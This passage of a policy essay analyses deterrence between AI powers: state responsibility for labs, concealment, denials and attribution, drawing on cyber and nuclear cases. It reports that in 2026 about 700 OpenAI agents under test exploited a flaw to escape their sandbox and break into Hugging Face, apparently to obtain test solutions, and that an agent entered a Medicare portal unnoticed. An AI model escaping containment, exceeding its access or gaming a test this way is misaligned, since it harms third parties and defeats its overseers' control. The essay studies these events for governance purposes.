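| Passive stake | No | No |
| Controlling stake | Yes, through the board | Only acts that the state used its control to bring about |
| Compulsory direction | Only if its powers cover halting work | Acts that the state directed |
| Custody of models | Only work that uses those models | The state's own use of the models, but not the lab's other work |
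| Full nationalization | Yes | Yes, if the lab becomes a government agency |

A golden share or a legal power to block training looks attractive because it lets the government stop a project without becoming responsible for the lab's other acts. The government might still be at fault for failing to use the power, especially under a due diligence standard.

Turning a lab into an agency carries the greatest legal risk. Under Article 7 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If OpenAI had been a government agency in June 2026, its AI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal would probably have counted as an act of the United States, even though nobody had ordered it. No court has decided how the rule applies to an AI agent, but if OpenAI had been an agency, Albanese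 probably could not have dealt with the breach by telephoning a chief executive.

A takeover may also frighten the accusing state, depending on what it fears. If it fears that a careless company will lose control of its AI, a takeover may reassure it, as long as it thinks the government will be more careful. But if it fears that the host state will use superintelligence to dominate others, a takeover gives that state direct control of the project. Guards, secrecy rules and military funding would be sensible protection for a dangerous model, but they would also be signs of a weapons program.

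The Cairo Review says the biggest danger is that the United States and China may each mistake the other's partial controls for militarization. It reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American labs add to the suspicion when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because a government that assumes the labs work closely with the state may take the comparison as a statement of official intent.

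A government has less reason to keep its AI labs private when an accusing state already treats them as arms of the government. If Beijing regards American labs as part of a military effort, for example, keeping them private does less to protect the United States from being punished for a weapons program. In the model of the host government's choice, the threshold of about 11% would then apply only to the extra risk that a takeover creates.

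## When would pressure lead to concealment?

Foreign pressure can lead to three kinds of concealment. A government can hide an AI project from its rivals, a firm can hide its work from its own government, and a firm can stop reporting incidents.

A government is most tempted to hide an AI project when it values the project highly, expects to be punished anyway, and thinks its rivals are unlikely to find out. In the model of the host government's choice, for instance, hiding was better than regulating when the chance of detection was below 17.5%. But secrecy is expensive for a commercial lab, which can't sell a model it can't announce and may struggle to attract investors. Alibaba announced its roadmap to superintelligence. A government that wanted such a company to work in secret would probably have to replace the money that publicity brings in.

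A firm might hide its work from its own government if it expects the government to restrict that work to satisfy a foreign complaint. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg got their export licenses by understating what their equipment could do. A government can catch its own firms more easily than a foreign rival can, since it can send inspectors and demand documents, but it may not want to look. Strict responsibility gives it a reason to look, because it is responsible even for what its firms do without its knowledge, but also a reason to keep quiet about anything the inspectors find.

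Staying silent about an incident takes the least effort, because the lab only has to hope that the victim doesn't notice the intrusion or can't trace it.

### The 2015 cyber agreement

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against serious hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that he might soon use them against China.

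The number of intrusions that outsiders observed fell sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counts 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures include every break-in still active that month, so some are counted in more than one month. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers said China seemed to be keeping its promise.

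But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also saw a drop just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, and suggested that someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The company attributed the longer decline to several causes. Xi was centralizing the military's cyber operations and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies were exposing Chinese hackers, and the US government was threatening and prosecuting them.

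MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 indictments when he discussed the decline. The decline started within months of the indictments, which fits his view but fits Xi's reforms equally well. American pressure may have worked, but the agreement itself was probably not the main cause.

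It is also unclear how much of the hacking stopped. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so a lower count could mean that there was less hacking or that the hackers hid it better. There were signs of both. One group seems to have stopped attacking organizations in the United States while continuing to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new tools were designed to avoid detection.

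Thirteen groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Lawfare noted that their targets included semiconductor companies and an American healthcare organization. Even these cases do not clearly violate the agreement, because stolen data about navigation technology, for example, could help either an army or a company.

Later prosecutions gave stronger evidence of concealment. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. According to the indictment, they worked for a company in Tianjin and, from about 2014, broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave them access to the clients' data. American officials said this violated China's promise. In 2021 the department charged three officers from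 the ministry's Hainan branch, along with a hacker, and said they had worked through a front company.

No trial has tested these accusations. If they are true, hackers working with the ministry were stealing commercial secrets while FireEye's count was falling. Pressure may have persuaded the Chinese military to hack less while intelligence officers and contractors carried on. A state that threatened a rival over AI would likewise have difficulty telling whether the rival had stopped its large training runs or continued them elsewhere.

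### The bombing of Osirak

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Iraq had agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. French staff were to manage the reactor until 1989, and France had promised to withhold fuel if Iraq misused it. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* recounts how Israel failed to stop the project through diplomacy, bad publicity, sabotage and assassination. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor.

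*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. Braut-Hegghammer described Iraq's earlier efforts as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). After the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly set up a program to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult way to get a bomb. The program was very inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

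The raid also made Iraq harder to watch, because the new program had no French managers or monitors. When an American-led coalition bombed Iraq in 1991, the coalition knew so little about the enrichment program that it missed significant parts, which international inspectors then had to destroy.

Defenders of the raid emphasize the delay it caused. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing" because it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* similarly concludes that the bombing delayed Iraq's nuclear development but did not end Saddam's search for a bomb. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found evidence that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program.

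*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses Iraqi archives to show that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, before the raid. He hoped they would neutralize Israel's nuclear threats so that he could fight a long conventional war against it. The raid did not create this desire, but it may have turned it into an organized program.

Both sides accept that enriching uranium brought Iraq close to a bomb more slowly than a working plutonium program would have. They disagree about whether Osirak would ever have led to such a program. The Arms Control Association considers this unlikely, because Iraq would have had to shut down the reactor at the right moments, remove fuel and falsify records in front of French staff and international inspectors. If that is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that outsiders could monitor, and Iraq replaced it with a program that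 they could not. But Israel did not know in 1981 how well the monitoring would work, and it had good reason to distrust Saddam.

Israel bombed Iraq's reactor even though Iraq had accepted inspections, so Saddam had little reason to think openness would protect his next project. A host government that lets foreigners inspect its AI labs would want some assurance that no one will use the inspectors' findings to choose targets.

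The effect of an attack may also depend on how easily the target can rebuild. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested as a plausible hypothesis that a state with little nuclear technology might give up its program after an attack, whereas an advanced state might speed its program up. If this also holds for AI, sabotage would be least likely to dissuade the United States and China, which have the most engineers and chips to rebuild with.

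In a more recent case, Iran told the IAEA on June 12, 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, the agency later said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that inspectors had still not been able to visit the affected sites a year after the attacks. The inspectors can no longer rule out that Iran is secretly building a bomb, though this does not mean that it is.

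### Can rivals see an AI project?

MAIM requires states to recognize a dangerous AI project early enough to sabotage it. AI Frontiers doubts that they can. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. DeepSeek released R1 publicly, and a government might find it even harder to judge a project that a rival wanted to keep secret.

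Progress could also come too fast for spies to report it in time, and they would have many labs to watch, some with several sites. Spying might itself provoke the rival, because a state that steals information to monitor a rival's project could use the same information to catch up.

A state without clear information about a rival's AI projects may overlook a dangerous one or attack a harmless one. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service.

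Such false alarms could be common. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has 100 large data centers, five of which contain dangerous projects, and that a spy agency flags 90% of the dangerous sites and 10% of the ordinary ones. On average it will flag 4.5 dangerous sites and 9.5 ordinary ones, so only about a third of its warnings will be correct. If concealment reduces the share of dangerous sites it catches to 50%, it will flag 2.5 dangerous sites and the same 9.5 ordinary ones, so only about a fifth of its warnings will be correct. A state that attacked every flagged site would then mostly hit harmless data centers and still miss half the dangerous ones.

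MAIM makes this worse by giving the leading state a reason to understate its progress, since the state that appears closest to superintelligence is the most likely target. AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to make itself look less advanced. Its rivals might then disbelieve honest statements as well.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that large data centers are very hard to hide. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, need rows of cooling equipment and take many months to build. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks them using satellite images and public permits, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better. AI Frontiers agrees that states should monitor data centers but argues that relying too heavily on this monitoring would be unwise.

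The reply works well if a state wants to build a large data center in secret, but less well if it wants to hide what an existing one is doing, because a satellite cannot tell whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. A limit on the size of data centers would therefore be easier to check than a limit on what labs may train in them.

The chance of detection may also differ between countries. AI Frontiers describes security at American labs as "shockingly lax" and Chinese labs as much harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese labs release their models openly. If so, the Chinese government would be more tempted than the American government to hide a project under the same threat. Better security at American labs would protect their secrets from theft but make it harder for China to confirm that the labs were respecting a limit.

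### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident can be harder to trace than a data center. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the test environment's only internet access was through a utility for installing software. The models found an unknown flaw in the utility, escaped through it and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that the company held the solutions to the test. An independent investigation cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part.

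Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct what had happened. But it could not determine which model was behind the attack, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*.

OpenAI did not know either. It had failed to notice what its own agents were doing, and became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face knew there had been an attack but not who was responsible. The public found out because Hugging Face announced the break-in and OpenAI then admitted, on July 21, that the agents were its own.

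Even without OpenAI's admission, investigators with legal powers and more time might have traced the break-in to its source, since Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. But a government under attack might not wait for them to finish.

Other incidents became public because companies looked for them. The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three intrusions that it had missed. A misunderstanding had left the test environments unsealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. Cameron points out that nobody has said how often models have crossed boundaries that their developers thought were closed, or how many of those cases the developers reported.

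### Why penalties can discourage disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. HSF Kramer notes that the European Commission could enforce this duty from August 2026, but that whether an incident counts as serious depends on its consequences. In the United States, Slabe cites a legal analysis that found new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face.

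In response to OpenAI's admission, fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls, and on August 24 Alabama subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection laws. Slabe argues for going further, with a criminal offense like the one Australia is considering. To avoid conviction, a company would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions.

Such penalties encourage labs to prevent incidents, but they can also encourage labs to conceal them. Suppose a lab discovers an incident that outsiders have a 10% chance of uncovering. It will face a penalty of 20 units if it reports the incident, or 50 if it stays silent and outsiders find out. The expected penalty for silence is only 5 units, so the lab does better by saying nothing. The government could make reporting the better choice by reducing the penalty for a reported incident to less than 5 units, raising the penalty for a concealed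 one to more than 200, or raising the chance of detection above 40%, if the other values stayed the same.

Penalties can also discourage a lab from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to review its old tests. A lab that expected to be punished for whatever it found might skip the review, and could then say truthfully that it knew of no incidents.

Slabe's reasonable-precautions defense would help careful labs, which could report an incident with less fear of conviction. Careless labs would still have a strong reason to stay silent, even though their incidents are probably the ones regulators most need to know about.

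There is no clear sign yet that penalties have stopped labs from disclosing incidents. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after receiving Alabama's subpoena, though it took weeks to do so. It will probably escape punishment in Australia, so the case is weak evidence of what a lab would do if it expected disclosure to bring severe penalties.

Foreign pressure can make the host government want to conceal incidents too. If an accusing state punishes the government for every incident that its labs disclose, the government has a reason to keep their reports confidential or stop asking for them. This danger is greater under strict responsibility than under a due diligence standard, because under due diligence the reports can help the government show that it was supervising its labs. Legal protection for those who report incidents could make the labs more willing to submit reports.

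A firm's silence can also be dangerous for its host government. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and OpenAI had said nothing. The Chinese government would have known only that a sophisticated attacker, possibly an American lab, had broken into one of its leading AI companies. If it had asked the US government for an explanation, American officials might have denied involvement without knowing whether the denial was true.

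## When would a government disown its firms?

If American officials denied involvement in a break-in without first asking the labs, their denial could be true or false, and the accusing state would learn little from it. Denials take little effort, so governments often start with one. A government is most likely to keep denying involvement when the accuser cannot prove that the government and the firm worked together, or when the accuser has its own reasons to accept the denial.

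### True and false denials

A government that disowns a firm denies both knowledge and support. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, reviews a book by the researcher Tim Maurer that describes three relationships between states and hackers. Under delegation, the state gives tasks to a group it effectively controls. The United States does this, mostly openly, with contractors such as Raytheon. Under orchestration, the state gives money or practical help to a group that shares its ideology. Since 2012, for example, Iran has coordinated and funded students who previously hacked on their own.

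Maurer calls the third relationship "sanctioning", meaning that the state knowingly tolerates hackers on its territory as long as they attack targets abroad. He considers this the usual arrangement in the former Soviet Union, which has many skilled programmers, few jobs for them and weak law enforcement.

A government that delegated an attack is lying if it disowns the attackers, as Russia did for years with Wagner. A government that orchestrates a group may truthfully say that it did not order a particular attack, but not that it gave the group no support. If it merely tolerates the group, it can deny supporting the attack, but it cannot deny knowing about such attacks in general. Only a government that neither knew nor helped can honestly deny both knowledge and support, as the US government probably could have in June 2026, when even OpenAI had not noticed that its agent was inside the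 Medicare portal.

These relationships change over time. In Maurer's account, China tolerated hackers under Jiang Zemin, orchestrated them under Hu Jintao and delegated to them under Xi Jinping. The contractors whom American prosecutors accused of hacking for China after 2015 would be an example of delegation. A denial that was true of a group ten years ago may therefore be false today.

Even an unconvincing denial can help a government legally. Hakmeh et al. (2026) write in *Holding cyber proxies to account* that the thresholds for attributing private conduct to a state are so high that Russia often evades responsibility for its proxies. Other countries can still prosecute the individual hackers they can identify.

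A due diligence standard makes denials less useful, because the accuser does not have to show that the government gave any orders. Maurer describes a version under which a state must not *knowingly* let proxies harm other countries from its territory, so a host can escape blame by showing that it did not know. A stricter version would also hold the host responsible if it should have known. Under that version, a government that claimed to be unaware of its largest lab's main training run would be admitting that it had supervised the lab badly.

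Closer control of proxies makes denial harder, but Maurer thinks governments should want it anyway because it helps them limit escalation and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. But foreign pressure may not produce closer control. Maurer warns that if the United States makes the consequences of hacking only a little worse, hackers will probably just get better at avoiding detection.

### The Khan network

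Abdul Qadeer Khan founded the program that gave Pakistan nuclear weapons. In late 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave Pakistan evidence that the country's nuclear technology had gone abroad, and the government opened an investigation. According to China Daily (2004), a Pakistani military official said Khan had confessed to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs, hardware and materials for enriching uranium.

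On February 4, 2004, Khan apologized on Pakistani television. He said that the sales had taken place during the previous two decades and that no government official had ever authorized them (Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*). President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and called him a national hero. The Los Angeles Times (2004) quoted Musharraf as saying that all the proliferation had taken place "under the supervision or orders" of Khan.

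Musharraf also refused to allow international supervision of Pakistan's nuclear program (Gul, 2004). The foreign minister promised to share "all information" with the IAEA but rejected any role for the agency in the investigation (The Washington Times, 2004). Khan stayed under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let American intelligence officials question him.

In September 2004 Pakistan's parliament passed a law controlling exports of nuclear and biological weapons technology. NTI's *A.Q. Khan Revelations* gives the penalties as up to 14 years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about $86,500) and the loss of all property. In April the UN Security Council had ordered every country to adopt such controls, so Pakistan could tighten its law without admitting that its officials had done anything wrong.

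It is unclear whether the government was telling the truth. Khan ran a state laboratory, and investigators detained two retired brigadiers who had been responsible for its security. Democracy Now!'s *Pakistani Nuclear Scientist Seeks Pardon* (2004) cited sources in Pakistan who said that the military and Musharraf had known of Khan's dealings and backed them. Four years later Khan said his confession had been false (Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*). But he was hoping for a pardon when he confessed and for release from house arrest when he retracted the confession, so neither statement is reliable.

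Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said that Khan "was not working alone". The longer quotation in Newsline (2004) shows that ElBaradei was talking at least partly about suppliers in other countries, so he was not necessarily accusing Pakistan's government.

The US government did not publicly challenge Pakistan's story. The Washington Times reported that it was reluctant to criticize Musharraf's government over what that government might have known, and a State Department spokesman left the investigation to Pakistan. The United States needed Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda. *Musharraf pardons nuclear scientist in weapons probe*, in the Southeast Missourian, quotes a remark that "without Musharraf, the whole war on terror would be compromised." David Kay, a former chief US weapons inspector, said he could think of nobody who deserved a pardon less, but in June the United States named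 Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Its acceptance of the story is therefore better evidence that it needed Pakistan's help than that it believed the story.

The denial let Pakistan keep its weapons program closed to foreigners and preserve its alliance with the United States. It also spared the army an open trial. But Musharraf had to humiliate a popular hero and abandon the claim that no sales had taken place.

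The denial might have been less useful in court. Because Khan ran a state laboratory, Pakistan could have been responsible for what he did in his official capacity even if he had disobeyed orders. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an accuser would have struggled to find an obligation the sales breached.

### Russia and REvil

REvil was a gang that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In July 2021 it demanded $70 million after attacking customers of Kaseya, an American software company. President Biden told President Putin that he expected Russia to act against such gangs on its territory even if the state did not sponsor them. In Maurer's terms, Biden was accusing Russia of toleration. Russia denied responsibility for the attacks.

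On January 14, 2022, the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence service, announced that it had dismantled the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States. Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022) reported that 25 addresses were raided and that the suspects faced up to seven years in prison. According to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022), the US government welcomed the arrests and believed that one suspect was responsible for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier.

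Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time. Many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tensions over the troops, according to Krebs on Security's *At Request of U.S., Russia Rounds Up 14 REvil Ransomware Affiliates* (2022). But a White House official told reporters that the United States did not consider the arrests related to Ukraine (Ligon (2022)). The official had a reason to deny a link, because acknowledging one might have encouraged Russia to ask for something in return. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

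The denial allowed Russia to arrest the gang without admitting to anything. The US government could accept that REvil was not a state agency, because it wanted arrests and did not need to prove that Russia had ordered the attacks. But the arrests undermined any claim that Russia was unable to stop such gangs. It raided 25 addresses when relations with Washington required it, which suggests that it had chosen not to act earlier.

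Russia benefits from leaving its relationships with cyber proxies unclear. Chatham House (2026) describes the disorder among these proxies as an advantage, because it obscures who carried out an attack and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

Neither Pakistan nor Russia let the accuser question the suspects freely. Both were willing to act against some of their own people, but an independent interrogation might have revealed what officials knew. An AI lab's executives and engineers could be equally dangerous witnesses, particularly if the government had asked for the work it was now disowning.

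### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers. One of them may get a chance to attack. The defender then sees a clue, such as the location of a server or the style of the malicious code, and decides whom to punish. It may detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

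In the model, the defender gains *y* from punishing a suspect, but loses 1 unit if the suspect is innocent. The defender therefore punishes a suspect when *y* is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If *y* is 0.3, for instance, it punishes only when it is more than 70% sure that the suspect is guilty.

This gives one attacker a reason to welcome another's aggression. Suppose countries A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack, and that A takes it 20% of the time and B 50%. A clue that points to B appears in 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's, and never appears without an attack. A defender that sees the clue is 88% sure that B is guilty, and punishes B. If A starts taking 80% of its opportunities, the same clue leaves the defender only 65% sure, so B escapes punishment. B can then risk attacking more often, which makes A look less suspicious.

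Attackers seem to understand that they can shift blame to another suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

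The AI break-ins of 2026 may provide similar cover, because a government that used AI agents to attack a foreign network could hope the victim would suspect an accident at an American lab.

In the model, reducing false alarms improves deterrence, but some other improvements in attribution weaken it. In one of the paper's examples, the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but the code is missing, the United States is now less sure that North Korea is guilty and less willing to retaliate. North Korea therefore attacks 33% of the time instead of 25%. An accusing state that learned to recognize some AI projects as government work might likewise be too ready to believe denials about the others.

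Baliga and colleagues treat each attacker as a single actor, but an accuser deciding whether to believe a denial has to treat the host government and the firm as separate suspects. American investigators had this problem with Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into US networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

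If the model applies to governments and firms, a government with many badly supervised labs can plausibly blame one of them for its own attack. This gives it a reason not to supervise them better.

### Do denials reduce retaliation?

An attacker may deny responsibility even when the victim knows who it is. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, give the example of the "little green men", Russian soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in 2014. There was little doubt about where they came from, but the missing insignia gave Russia political cover.

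Sukin and Hedgecock ran survey experiments on how cadets at the US Military Academy would respond to proxy attacks or cyberattacks. The cadets were more likely to favor escalation after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one, but they preferred less intense retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are near the bottom of the escalation ladder, where escalating is less dangerous.

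Williamson (2023), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, asked Americans in three surveys about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When proxies carried out the attacks, respondents blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less inclined to sanction its senior leaders. But using proxies did not change respondents' views on more forceful US responses.

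Both studies found that proxies do not prevent retaliation, but they differ on whether proxies make it milder. Neither studied leaders who would have to live with the consequences of a war.

In the model of the host government's choice, disowning a firm lowered the chance of a penalty. If Sukin and Hedgecock are right, it may instead lower the size of the penalty. Suppose a denial halves the penalty from 150 units to 75. Disowning then yields 100 − 75*p*, which is more than the 55 units from regulating whenever *p* is below 60%. The original threshold was 30%. A government could therefore do better by disowning its firm than by regulating it, even if it thought retaliation was slightly more likely than not.

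Other scholars doubt that using proxies still makes sense. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". Canfil, in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, points out that governments normally delegate work to agents who specialize in it. If military and intelligence agencies have the best hackers, a state gains no expertise by using outsiders. Deniability may be the main benefit left, and it helps little if victims blame the state anyway.

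This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because companies build the best models. A government that wants the most capable AI has good reason to rely on a private lab even if nobody believes its denials.

### How much should an accuser learn from a denial?

Suppose an accusing state thinks there is a 40% chance that the host government secretly backs a dangerous AI project. Almost any host would deny this, so assume that 90% of governments that back such a project would deny it, and 95% of those that don't back one would too.

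Out of 100 governments in this position, 40 back their projects, and 36 of those deny it. The other 60 do not back them, and 57 of those also deny backing them. So 36 of the 93 denials are false, and a denial lowers the accuser's estimate of the chance that the government backs the project only from 40% to 39%.

Now suppose the accuser asks the host to shut the project down and let inspectors check. A government that backs the project would have to give up something it wants, so only 10% of backers accept, compared with 70% of non-backers. The same calculation gives the accuser's estimate after each possible response. All the percentages are invented.

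| Host government's response | Backers that respond this way | Non-backers that respond this way | Accuser's new estimate that the host backs the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies backing the project | 90% | 95% | 39% |
| Does not deny it | 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Accepts an inspected shutdown | 10% | 70% | 9% |
| Refuses an inspected shutdown | 90% | 30% | 67% |

A denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent governments are almost equally likely to issue one. A government's response to the shutdown is better evidence because the two respond so differently.

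An innocent government may still have good reason to refuse inspectors, who might steal the lab's secrets or help choose targets for an attack. If only 30% of innocent governments would accept inspectors, a refusal raises the accuser's estimated probability of guilt to just 46%. Pakistan's refusal to admit the IAEA was likewise weak evidence, because few nuclear-armed states would let foreigners investigate their weapons laboratories.

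A government that backed the project may also accept an inspected shutdown if it can continue the work at another site. If half of backers could do this, and 70% of non-backers would still accept, acceptance would lower the estimate only to 32%. Acceptance is therefore most informative when the project would be hard to move.

### How deniable are AI projects?

A government would find it difficult to disown a frontier lab's main training runs. They need many advanced chips, often bought under export licenses, and so much electricity that utilities and local authorities have to cooperate. The host government could hardly claim not to know the data center existed. It could still deny supporting the project, but the denial would be harder to believe if the lab had government contracts or had lent engineers to an intelligence agency.

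The government could more credibly deny knowing about a lab's accidents. The attack on Hugging Face surprised OpenAI itself, so it could plausibly have surprised officials too. A shutdown would also be easier for inspectors to verify at a large lab, because it would be hard to move that much equipment unnoticed. An accuser that doubts the government's denial can ask for better evidence.

A government can more easily disown a small developer truthfully. The developer might adapt an existing model and run agents on a few dozen rented chips, far fewer than the roughly 330 at which the American rule on overseas data centers applies. The developer, the data center and the victim could be in three different countries, and the governments of the first two might know nothing about the project.

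But a small company would also make a good front for an intelligence agency. The accuser could test the host's denial by passing on what it knows and asking for an arrest or a shutdown, as Biden did with Russia. After that, the host could no longer claim ignorance. Acting against a small company would be weaker evidence of innocence than closing a large lab, because a guilty government would lose less.

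Open-weight models raise a different problem because anyone can download them. Suppose criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. The Chinese government could truthfully say that neither it nor the developer knew about the attack. The US government might reply that China should not have allowed the model's release, which would accuse China of carelessness rather than of supporting the attack.

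An inspected shutdown would be useless here, because the developer could delete its own copy while thousands of others remained in use. China could offer to help trace the attackers or restrict future releases. But even a government that had secretly supported the attack could promise stricter rules for the next model without losing much, so the promise would do little to clear China of suspicion.

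Open models could also help an attacker pass as someone else. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate a country that is already aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A state that wanted the United States to blame China could run its operation on a popular Chinese model. American companies and criminals can download the same model, so its use in an attack would be poor evidence that the Chinese government was responsible.

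## Which reactions make AI deterrence more stable, and which less?

An accusing state that can't tell who is behind an AI project may tolerate a real danger or punish an innocent government. The host government's reaction can make either mistake more likely. Regulation that outsiders can check helps stability most, and concealment usually helps least. Taking over, disowning or defending a lab can each ease some kinds of dispute and worsen others.

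### Five tests of stability

Deterrence between AI powers is more likely to be stable if it passes five tests:

- Other states can see the project.
- They know whom to hold answerable for it.
- The host government can stop it.
- Both sides can tell an accident from a hostile act.
- No one gains by striking early.

Published work on MAIM answers part of this question. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, including a limit that rivals can monitor and a threat that outweighs what the other side would gain by crossing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side must be able to see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them if needed, and that states could improve both abilities. MIRI's list does not cover whether a government can control its labs, because it treats the American and Chinese governments as the parties. But MIRI does warn that a government may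 let private firms push ahead because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning.

An accuser may mistake a lab's accident for an attack, and a host may mistake a failed training run for sabotage. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the difficulty of attribution as one of MAIM's weaknesses. AI Frontiers replies that the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not anyone can trace the saboteur. That may be true before an attack, but afterward a host that can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country.

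Whether a state gains by striking early depends on what it would lose by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the upfront cost. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 when π is 50% and 9,100 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack lower π and so make waiting safer.

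The paper argues that the AGI race has no such safeguard. It assumes that a state that controlled AGI would dominate everyone else, so a rival that waited could not punish it. But Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon and might leave dozens ready to launch. If he is right, a state that fell behind could still protect itself, and would have less reason to attack during the race.

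The table compares each reaction with a starting point in which a private lab works fairly openly under light regulation.

| Reaction | Seeing the project | Knowing whom to hold answerable | Stopping the project | Recognizing accidents | Removing the gain from an early strike | Basis for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation that outsiders can check | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better | Export-control cases; reasoning for AI |
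| Takeover | Worse | Better | Better | Worse | Worse at first | Mostly reasoning |
| Concealment | Worse | Worse | Mixed | Worse | Worse once rivals suspect it | Evidence from weapons programs |
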